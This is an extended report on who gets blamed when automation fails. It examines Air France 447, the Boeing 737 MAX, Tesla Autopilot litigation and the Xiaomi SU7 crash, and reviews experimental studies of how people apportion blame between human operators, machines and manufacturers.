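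The regulation did not apply to a French airliner over the ocean, but international rules similarly make the pilot in command responsible, whether or not he or she is handling the controls. On Flight 447, the pilot in command was the captain, who was out of the cockpit when the trouble began. Before leaving, he had implied that the less experienced copilot would stand in for him, but he never said so in front of both copilots. Because he was away, he could not use his authority for the first minute and a half. The rule does not excuse the airline or the manufacturer.

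Elish uses guidance for small aeroplanes to argue that certification treats a timely handover as correct functioning. The A330 falls under separate rules for large aeroplanes, which also assume that pilots need only a few seconds to respond when an autopilot malfunctions and steers the plane wrongly. The autopilot on Flight 447 instead disconnected when its data became unreliable, and the copilot announced within seconds that he had the controls. The handover succeeded by the standard of timeliness, but the crew did not understand why they had to take control.

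The BEA's findings support her argument better than her own citation does. Certification assumes a suitably trained crew without exceptional skills, but regulators had no method for checking whether training was suitable. The probes exceeded the certification standard, which did not represent conditions at high altitude. The safety assessment classed a total loss of airspeed readings as "major", well below "catastrophic", on the assumption that pilots would diagnose the failure quickly. The combination of plane and crew was largely untested, even though each component could pass its own test.

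### From acquittal to conviction

All three pilots died, so the criminal case concerned only Airbus and Air France. In April 2023, a Paris court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It found that they had been imprudent but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). It still held them liable under civil law. The prosecutors had asked for an acquittal but then appealed it.

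According to Zougmore's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026), the prosecution argued at the appeal trial in autumn 2025 that the companies were criminally responsible despite the pilots' errors. The Paris Court of Appeal agreed on 21 May 2026, convicting both companies and fining each the maximum of €225,000.

The two courts disagreed mainly about causation. If the pilots' errors were an independent cause, nobody could be certain that better training or earlier warnings would have prevented the crash. The appeal judges treated those errors as part of a chain of events that the companies had started. Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026) reports that they criticised the first court for ignoring this "causal chain" and described an accumulation of faults over time. Airbus had underestimated how serious the probe failures were and had not properly informed the airlines. The case against Air France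 concerned its training and the information it gave its crews.

This is the prior-fault argument applied to companies, and it is persuasive up to a point. But The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible", which goes further than the BEA's evidence. Poor training explains why a pilot might mishandle the first few seconds, but it explains less well why he pulled back on the stick for so long when other crews with similar training had not. The court could have convicted the companies without holding them solely responsible, since more than one party can contribute to a death.

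The judgment refutes the claim that only the pilots were blamed, at least in law and for now. Both companies have appealed to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal matters, which will review points of law but not retry the facts. The companies had remained civilly liable even after their earlier acquittal.

The AF447 case also provides unusually direct evidence for Elish's theory, because Air France and Airbus had consistently denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error, according to The Standard. At Three Mile Island, blaming the operators could not clear the utility that employed them. French criminal law, by contrast, holds a company responsible for offences by its governing bodies and representatives, and an ordinary pilot is neither. Air France could therefore benefit from blaming its own pilots. The pilots' union defended them and joined the case at the start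 of the judicial investigation, as TourMaG's *Crash du vol AF447* reports. The same article links to another whose headline calls the crew's responsibility total and damning.

The companies were eventually convicted, but by some measures they escaped blame. The conviction took 17 years, Khaleej Times estimates that the fines equal a few minutes of either company's revenue, and no executive stood trial. Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son and leads a Brazilian victims' association, told Associated Press that he still wanted prison sentences for those in charge at the time.

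### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two 737 MAX crashes, the pilots were already flying by hand when an automatic function began to work against them, so no autopilot handed over control. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. To make the plane handle like older 737s, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack. When the reading was too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. If the sensor was wrong, MCAS could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds, and it could start again about five seconds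 after the pilot had corrected this. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The design depended on the pilots to stop a false activation. According to the US House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing assumed that they would respond within four seconds. In that time the stabiliser, moving at about 0.27 degrees a second, would move a little over 1 degree. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, long enough for MCAS to complete its full movement, and judged the result catastrophic. One person's reaction cannot establish a typical time, but a test pilot in a simulator is unlikely to be unusually slow, so the result should at least have prompted more tests.

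Boeing's later simulator tests made the problem look easier than it was. In a 2019 report on Boeing's design assumptions, the NTSB found that the tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it. In the real flights, the bad sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts about speed and altitude. The crews had to pick out the fault that mattered from all of these, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

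The pilots could, however, stop MCAS by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same plane with the same fault did this after several minutes and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched the motor off, but their plane was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

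Early criticism focused on the pilots and Lion Air's maintenance. After the first crash, Boeing stressed that existing procedures covered unwanted stabiliser movement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a change to the flight manual telling crews to follow those procedures, and let the plane keep flying. The main protection against a second crash was therefore still the pilots' response. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. After the second crash, Boeing's chief executive said that the pilots had not completely followed the procedures, and a senior member of Congress claimed that American-trained pilots would have coped.

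By then, though, blame was moving to Boeing. Regulators around the world had grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again for 20 months. Boeing dismissed its chief executive in December 2019. In January 2021, it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors tried one of them, Mark Forkner. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. A judge dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025 at the government's request, after the company agreed to a further settlement.

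### Why the blame moved faster

The second crash probably mattered most. Two crews from different airlines had now lost the same new model within five months, in much the same way, which pointed to the plane rather than the crews. Blame and regulation both changed more after this crash, in Ethiopia, than in the months between the two. The Pitot probes had also been involved in earlier incidents, but nobody had died in those, so few people outside aviation had heard of them.

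The flight recorder data also differed. The MAX pilots were pulling against a machine that kept pushing the nose down, while a pilot on Flight 447 pulled a sound aircraft into a stall. It is much easier to imagine him letting go of the stick than to imagine what the Lion Air crew should have thought about a system they had never heard of. Concealment made Boeing's position worse still, because it gave prosecutors an offence they could prove without settling how well the pilots had flown.

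Elish would expect a moral crumple zone where a system performs as designed, but MCAS and the Airbus computers both responded as designed to the readings they received. Blame still reached the designers of MCAS, because investigators and the public came to see the design itself as the defect. The two cases differ in too many ways, including the legal systems they went through, to show which difference was decisive.

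The final Ethiopian report, published in 2022, attributed the crash of Flight 302 to MCAS. The NTSB and the BEA agreed that MCAS had played a central part, but objected that the Ethiopian investigators had not adequately examined what the crew did.

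## Who is held liable when driver assistance fails in a private car?

Someone who buys a car with driver assistance supervises automation much as an airline pilot does, but with little or no training rather than years of it. With Level 2 assistance, the driver must watch the road and remains responsible throughout, so their formal duty hardly changes when the system switches off.

### Instructions and advertising

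Tesla's Level 2 system, Autopilot, combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car in front. In the owner's manual for the 2019 Model S, Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads. It also warned that the cruise control "can cancel unexpectedly at any time for unforeseen reasons". Drivers had to be ready to take over at any moment, with no guaranteed amount of time to do so.

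Tesla's publicity gave a different impression. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, lists examples. In one commercial, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". The company meant to praise the car, but the line also fairly describes the driver's role in a moral crumple zone. In 2016 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem". In April 2019 he predicted that within about a year, human intervention would make the cars less safe.

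It is less clear how many drivers believed this. In a German survey commissioned by Tesla, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself. The survey result does not measure how many drivers knew the car was not self-driving but still expected too much of it, for example that it would brake for a parked truck.

### What federal investigators found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, examined Tesla's Autopilot after a fatal crash in 2016 and identified no defect. It opened a new investigation in August 2021 because several Teslas had hit emergency vehicles attending earlier accidents. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) covers 16 such crashes, including some with road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact.

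Where video existed, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds. At 70 mph, hard braking takes about two of those seconds under the time-budget formula, leaving six to notice the danger and react. An attentive driver could usually have stopped, but not by waiting for Autopilot to switch off.

NHTSA had detailed data for 11 of the crashes. None of those drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although all the cars registered hands on the steering wheel. Nine of the cars gave no reminder to pay attention before the last minute, and four of them gave none at all during that period of Autopilot use. Most of these drivers were therefore doing what the car checked for. A steering-wheel sensor cannot detect where a driver is looking, so some of them may have been like the test-track drivers who watched an obstacle and relied on the car to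 deal with it.

NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the investigation in April 2024. It set aside about half, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups.

| Type of crash | Crashes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal collision | 211 | The Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to |
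| Loss of grip | 145 | The car left a wet or otherwise slippery road with Autosteer on |
| Accidental override | 111 | The driver switched off Autosteer, apparently without meaning to |

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal collisions with timing data, and for less than two seconds in 8. In a larger set of 135 crashes, 82 per cent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

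The accidental overrides look like cases of mode confusion. A firm enough turn of the wheel switched Autosteer off but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered it. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer briefly and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering.

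NHTSA concluded in its *ODI Resume* (2024) that Tesla had combined weak checks on attention with a system that encouraged drivers to trust it, and that this led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen driver warnings through a software update. NHTSA then opened a second inquiry to determine whether the update worked, and counted 20 crashes in cars that had received it.

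These findings count against drivers as well as Tesla. A driver who fails to see a fire engine for eight seconds has driven badly. But NHTSA has held since 2022 that driver misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly when the design makes that misuse foreseeable. NHTSA could not determine whether these drivers would have crashed without Autopilot, because it studied crashes rather than ordinary driving and found large gaps in Tesla's data.

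### Does the system switch off to shift the blame?

After NHTSA published the one-second figure in 2022, many people suspected that Tesla had designed Autopilot to switch off before a crash so that the company could leave the crash out of its statistics or tell a court that the human was driving.

The counting rules make it doubtful that Autopilot switches off just before impact to keep crashes out of the statistics. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Tesla's published safety figures have included crashes in which Autopilot switched off up to five seconds before impact. Switching off one second before impact therefore wouldn't remove a crash from either count. Tesla's five-second rule could miss some crashes that follow accidental overrides, since 12 of the 55 overrides that NHTSA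 studied closely led to a crash more than five seconds later.

Tesla doesn't learn about many crashes, and this leaves a much bigger gap in its data than the last second before impact does. The cars mostly send crash data only when an airbag or similar device has fired, and only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police involve an airbag. Tesla typically uses the same kind of event to calculate its published crash rates, so those rates may look better than they should.

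Tesla also has less legal motive than it seems to switch Autopilot off before a crash, because at Level 2 it can hold the driver responsible even when the system is on. A company might still benefit from telling reporters that the system was off at impact. But NHTSA did not allege any such purpose, and no internal document showing one is known to have become public.

A late disengagement can have ordinary causes. A driver who brakes or wrenches the wheel at the last moment switches the system off, and the software may disengage when it can no longer interpret the road. Automatic emergency braking, which intervened in about half of the 16 crashes, may also have contributed. NHTSA did not publish the cause in each case, so a worse explanation remains possible, but the timing alone is poor evidence of intent.

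When a driver assistance system shuts off in the last second before a crash, for whatever purpose, the driver has no useful chance to respond. The shutoff should therefore not count as evidence that a human was in control.

### The prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad

On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when it left a motorway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed both people in the Honda, Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez.

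Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. These were probably the first felony charges in the United States against a driver who was using a widely sold driver-assistance system. At a preliminary hearing, a Tesla engineer testified that the car had sensed a hand on the wheel. The data showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Riad pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt, and received probation in 2023.

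Autopilot did not stop for traffic lights in 2019, so it apparently worked as designed. That is one of the conditions under which Elish would expect the human to be blamed. Riad does not seem to have been wrongly blamed, since a driver who watches the road can see both the end of a motorway and a red light. But he could be convicted without anyone deciding whether Tesla should have let Autosteer continue onto a city street. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla, and the victims' families had to raise that question in civil suits.

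### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury did consider that question in 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's 45 mph limit on that road and took the car to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

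The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no warning and did not brake. Autopilot aborted 1.65 seconds before impact, for no recorded reason, and displayed a visual alert. McGee was looking at the floor, and even if he had reacted instantly, he would barely have had time to stop.

McGee himself was clearly at fault. He told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He later accepted that the junction had been in clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at that speed, and that stopping at signs was his responsibility, not the car's.

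The case against Tesla concerned the months before the crash. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car locked him out of Autosteer for inattention. He frequently pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla's systems recorded this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. It also let drivers turn on Autosteer on roads that its manual ruled out. The plaintiffs pointed out that General Motors already limited its competing system to suitable roads, and that the NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla in 2017.

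The 23 strikeouts are evidence of prior fault by both McGee and Tesla, because McGee ignored repeated warnings that he was not paying attention and Tesla had a record of it.

Judge Beth Bloom let the claims of defective design and inadequate warnings go to trial and dismissed two others. Tesla argued that McGee's admissions showed he was the sole cause of the crash. Bloom answered that an injury can have several legal causes, and that accepting a duty to drive safely is different from understanding what the system will do. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. A jury could believe that he knew he was in charge and still overestimated what Autopilot could do.

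Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. About a minute before the crash, the car had displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. The experts could still argue that a system that restricted or suspended his use of it would probably have made him more attentive, but no one can show that it would have done so on a particular evening.

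In August 2025 the jury assigned McGee 67 per cent of the responsibility and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so he did not have to pay his share of the award (The Express Tribune, 2025). Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

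The jury therefore held the driver twice as responsible as the manufacturer, but the manufacturer received a far larger bill. Both results are possible because punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct and do not measure its share in causing the harm. The verdict is good evidence that Tesla did not escape blame, although the jury also blamed McGee.

The plaintiffs also had an advantage that most earlier ones lacked, because jurors could compensate Benavides's family without rewarding a careless driver. Marquette University Law School's blog post *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* noted that the victim of an Autopilot crash was for the first time a third party. A driver who sued over his own injuries might still do badly, since Tesla had won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About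 Autopilot Defect* (2023).

Access to the data mattered too. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that Tesla had denied having key evidence from the car until the plaintiffs hired a forensic expert who recovered it. Most drivers could not afford such an expert. A manufacturer can influence who gets blamed far more effectively by controlling the crash records than by switching the system off a second early.

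### The appeal

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the company maintains that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect. The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that the car was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about its safety.

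Business groups have sided with Tesla. A manufacturers' association told the court that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). This describes the disputed duty fairly well, but the plaintiffs' claim is narrower. They argue that Tesla should not have built a system that made carelessness easier and then ignored the signs of it, without claiming that it had to stop every careless driver.

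The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported. That limit would help Tesla only if the court applied it to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. Three times that $42.6 million share is about $128 million, but three times the full $129 million is well above what the jury awarded.

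The punitive award is also vulnerable because a Florida state appeals court barred punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, in February 2025. That court considered the system "state-of-the-art" and compliant with industry and regulatory standards. Bloom was not bound by the decision and thought the evidence before her was stronger, especially on what Tesla knew and what other manufacturers had managed to do. The Eleventh Circuit could overturn the $200 million punitive award and still uphold the finding that Tesla was a third at fault.

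### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway near Tongling in eastern China, killing the driver and two passengers, all university students. A Level 2 driver-assistance system had been steering the car at 116 km/h towards a stretch where roadworks had closed the lane.

Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data. The system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. About a second later the driver took over, turning the wheel and braking. The car hit the barrier between two and four seconds after the warning, at about 97 km/h.

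A driver with the average reaction time of people given a five-second warning in Gold and colleagues' simulator would have needed 4.1 seconds to stop from that speed. The SU7's driver reacted about twice as fast. She did not brake as hard as the car allowed, but it would be unreasonable to blame her for how she handled those last seconds.

Any case against her would have to depend on what she did before the warning. The car had issued a distraction alert about 16 minutes before the crash and a hands-off-wheel alert about eight minutes before. Neither alert shows what she was doing when the roadworks came into view. The timeline also came from the company with the most to lose, and it left out how far away an attentive driver could have seen the barriers at night.

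Police investigated the crash, and Xiaomi gave them the car's data. With the driver dead, attention quickly turned to Xiaomi and other carmakers. In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving". That September, Xiaomi recalled almost 117,000 SU7s because their motorway assistance might not adequately recognise unusual situations or warn of them. As in the United States, the remedy was a software update.

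### Who pays and who is prosecuted

The three crashes had very different outcomes for the people and companies involved.

| Crash | Driver | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Gardena, 2019 | Convicted of vehicular manslaughter; probation | Not charged; families sued |
| Key Largo, 2019 | 67% of the fault; settled separately | 33% of the fault; owes $242.6 million unless the appeal succeeds |
| Tongling, 2025 | Died in the crash | Gave data to police; later recalled the model |

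Regulators have gone furthest in holding manufacturers partly responsible. In both countries, they have treated drivers' inattention as something manufacturers must design for, and the recalls cover whole fleets. A recall is a mild penalty when the repair is a software update, but it establishes that a warning in the manual is not enough to meet a company's duty.

There is much less evidence about juries. Fortune (2025) noted that suits against Tesla over crashes are often dismissed or settled, so few juries hear one. *Benavides* is only one verdict, and the case had unusually sympathetic plaintiffs and an unusually damaging record of warnings. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver "may not hold water with juries", and that caution is appropriate. Legislators could also reverse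 the trend. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems stalled in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

Driver assistance has barely changed criminal liability. Prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged a driver with homicide by drunk driving after a Ford using its BlueCruise assistance system killed two people in 2024. In February 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published a guiding case holding that a drunk man who had left the driving to his car's assistance system was still the driver. These cases show that a driver cannot hand criminal responsibility to a Level 2 system. Neither is a good example of a moral crumple zone, though, because driving drunk is a serious fault with or without automation.

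No manufacturer appears to have faced a homicide charge over a Level 2 crash, partly because, as in Tempe, the driver's offence is easier to prove. But the *Benavides* jury awarded punitive damages, which Florida allows against a carmaker only for "a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". The standard of proof was lower than in a criminal court. Even so, the award suggests that prosecutors' reluctance to charge companies does not show that a company's conduct is always less serious than the driver's.

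## Do people blame the human more than the machine?

Real crashes differ in too many ways to show whether people are biased against the human. Psychologists therefore use vignettes, which are short invented stories. They change one detail between versions, such as whether a person or a computer was steering, and ask participants to rate how much each party is to blame.

### When both drivers make a mistake

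The best-known experiments appeared in a preprint, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018). The journal version, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), added two more studies. In the first study, 786 Americans from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each read about one car in two crashes, both of which killed a pedestrian. The car had two drivers, either of which could be a human or a machine. The primary driver steered, while the backup watched and was supposed to step in if the primary made an error.

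In one crash, the primary driver was on a safe course, and the backup made the only mistake by steering into the pedestrian. Participants rated the backup's blame at 87 out of 100 when it was a human and 84 when it was a machine.

In the other crash, the primary driver kept heading towards the pedestrian and the backup did nothing, although swerving would have harmed nobody. The table gives the average ratings, which combine blame with causal responsibility.

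| Primary driver | Backup | Rating of primary driver | Rating of backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

Only the third row resembles driver assistance. The machine made the error and the human just failed to correct it, yet participants rated the human about 16 points higher.

However, they did not blame this human any more than one who had failed to correct another human. Instead, they blamed the machine less when its backup was a person. A machine that drove at a pedestrian received a blame rating of 68 when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was a person, although it behaved the same way in both cases. A second study found a larger drop, from 76 for a fully automated car to 60 for a machine with a human backup.

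It is not clear why. Participants rated the humans and the machines as equally competent, so they were not expecting less of the machine. They also did not put more blame on whoever had the last chance to act. Being the backup made almost no difference to the ratings in the first study and lowered them by about 7 points in the second.

The gap in blame between human and machine also shrank as the research became more realistic. Averaged across the two shared-control cars, the gap was about 20 points in the first study and 17 in the second. It fell to 11 points when Awad and colleagues presented the crash as a newspaper article to 375 people, and to 2.6 points when they gave such articles to a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. A third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, found a gap of 3.6 points.

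Awad and colleagues conclude that juries will tend to absolve manufacturers when both drivers make mistakes, so federal safety rules may have to take the place of lawsuits. They compare this with the years before the 1960s, when people blamed crashes on drivers and carmakers had little legal reason to protect occupants. The representative sample is the best guide to who might sit on a jury, and its gap of 2.6 points, though statistically reliable, is too small to give their argument much support. A gap of 17 to 20 points would support their concern about juries.

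### Blame for a failed takeover

Nothing in those stories made it hard for the backup to intervene. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) included a handover in the stories they used for *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. They recruited 250 people with driving licences through Prolific, another online platform, and excluded 12 who failed attention checks.

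Each participant read one of five versions of a crash. In all of them, the car had driven itself well for a long time, then met a situation it did not know and asked the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to do so. Just before this, the driver had been:

- watching the road and the car with full attention
- looking for a podcast for a few seconds
- thinking about dinner for a few seconds
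- reading news articles for a few minutes
- daydreaming about a holiday.

Participants held the driver far more responsible than anyone else, rating the driver about 65 points higher than the car and 56 points higher than its manufacturer. They blamed distracted drivers somewhat more than the attentive one, but the length of the distraction and whether the driver had chosen it made no significant difference. They blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had been using the screen.

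Participants recognised that distraction made drivers less aware and less able to take over. But those who thought the driver was less able did not hold the driver less responsible, nor did they shift any responsibility to the manufacturer. Beckers and colleagues conclude that the public's judgements break the HAVEit engineers' rule that responsibility should not exceed ability.

The participants' reasoning was more sensible than that conclusion suggests. In their written comments, most argued that the driver had chosen to use the system, should have known that it could fail, and was supposed to be supervising it. Under this prior-fault argument, a distracted driver's reduced ability is no excuse, because the distraction caused it. The few participants who mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react blamed the driver less.

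Participants also held the attentive driver mainly responsible, which is harder to explain because that driver had no earlier lapse. They may have thought that the driver could have avoided the crash. A rough calculation from the study's regression coefficients suggests that they rated the attentive driver's ability to deal with the situation at about 75 out of 100, compared with about 40 for the distracted drivers. The paper's title describes crashes that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid", but this was the researchers' judgement, based on the literature on takeovers. The researchers did not give participants that literature or tell them how able the driver was.

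Participants were probably too optimistic, given how many alert drivers on the test track hit an object in plain view. It is unclear whether learning about such results would change their minds.

Two features of the study may also have hidden distinctions that people would normally make. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody had to compare someone daydreaming with someone reading the news. The participants were also young, with a median age of 25, and about four in five had rarely or never driven a partly automated car.

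### The option of taking control

A driver who must supervise an automated system can neglect that duty. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) studied blame when the human has no such duty but could have taken control.

*The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes a study in which 136 Norwegians read about a person who in 2035 owned a fully autonomous car that was safer than human drivers. The car swerved into traffic and severely hurt two people. Half the participants learned that the car could only drive itself, and half that it also had a manual mode, which the owner had chosen not to use. The second group condemned the owner more, on questions about moral responsibility, criticism, punishment and anger. The result was the same for stories about a surgical robot, a program that reads X-rays and an automated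 investment adviser.

To test why, a further study had 454 Americans read about a fully autonomous car that injured a child. They were told either that the AI was as likely as a human to make mistakes or that it was less likely to. The car's manual mode made participants more inclined to see the human as a cause of the accident and to imagine the human preventing it. Both thoughts were associated with greater blame, and participants blamed the human even when told that the AI was less likely to make mistakes.

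This experiment is the closest to variable autonomy, because it changes only whether control could have passed to the human. The car never handed over control or prompted the owner to take it. The experiment also comes closer than the other studies to showing undeserved blame. If the automated mode was safer, the owner made the better choice before the trip, so the prior-fault argument, which depends on a bad choice, would not apply. In the participants' defence, an owner with a manual mode might have noticed the swerve and taken over, but people seldom manage that kind of reaction after a long period of automation.

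According to Dinerstein, the manual mode reduced the liability participants assigned to the car's manufacturer, but they still held the manufacturer more liable than the owner. In the surgical, X-ray and investment stories, they also held the company or hospital behind the machine more liable than the human operator.

Beckers and colleagues found the reverse, and the most obvious difference between the studies is the duty to supervise. Their driver had to watch the road, whereas the owner of a fully autonomous car did not. Participants seem to have taken that difference seriously. A manufacturer that writes a duty to supervise into its manual may therefore change how the public judges a crash, as well as its own legal position.

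### When people judge the machine more harshly

Several experiments have found that people blame automated cars more than human drivers. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) ran two studies to test whether people make allowances for mistakes in hard driving situations. Participants made allowances for both kinds of driver, but blamed the automated vehicle more regardless of difficulty.

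The largest of these experiments, with 2,647 participants, found a small difference. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) asked participants to play an investigator of a crash in which either a taxi driver or a self-driving car had hit another car at a busy junction and injured its driver. Given few details, participants assigned the self-driving car 64 points of blame and the taxi driver 60. The difference disappeared after the researchers told them whether the taxi driver or self-driving car had intended or wanted the crash, could have foreseen and prevented it, and had tried to prevent it.

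The company behind the vehicle received much more blame when the car drove itself (68 points) than when it employed a human driver (35 points). People seem to excuse companies for automation failures mainly when they can blame a human at the controls instead.

Stojilović and colleagues also found, contrary to their expectation, that participants put slightly more blame on a driver or car that was unable to prevent the crash than on one that was able to. Beckers and colleagues likewise found that being less able did not reduce blame. Trying to prevent the crash did reduce it, and had a larger effect than ability or foreseeability. This could be bad for drivers in a sudden handover, because someone with half a second to respond has no time to do anything that would look like an effort.

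In *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023), participants judged the choices of automated cars in life-and-death dilemmas as less morally permissible than the same choices by human drivers. One suggested explanation is that people can easily imagine themselves facing the driver's conflict. The same sympathy might not help someone who was supposed to be supervising an automated car, because people can just as easily imagine themselves watching the road and braking.

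These results conflict with the first group much less than they seem. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, notes that the direction of the difference depends on the comparison. Franklin and Stojilović compared a crash caused by a machine with one caused by a person, while Awad compared a machine and a person who both made mistakes in the same crash. Someone can think that a self-driving car deserves more blame than a careless taxi driver, and also that a car deserves less blame when a person was supposed to be watching it.

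In Awad's second study, a human driver and a fully automated car each received about 76 points of blame when either was the sole driver and failed to swerve. The machine was blamed less than the human only when the two shared control.

The findings also depend on which parties people are asked to rate. Stojilović and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) as showing that people blame automated cars less than human drivers. But *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reports that people in the same experiment held manufacturers and the government more responsible when the car was autonomous. A study that measured only blame for the car and the driver would miss that. The ambulance study also cites Zhai and colleagues' finding that people held humans less responsible as vehicles became more automated, partly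 because they thought the human had less control. So people make allowances for a loss of control when it comes from the type of car, even if they make none for a distracted driver.

People can hold a machine partly responsible even when it only gives warnings. Longin and colleagues (2023) found that people divided responsibility between a driver and a warning system when the system used AI, but not when it was purely mechanical, although they regarded both systems as mere tools. They also gave the AI more credit for accidents avoided than blame for accidents that happened.

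### Teammates and overseers

Newer studies have moved beyond cars. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants. Participants were given a story about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The story did not reveal whose fault it was. Participants rated the human member's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher when the other member was an AI than when it was another human.

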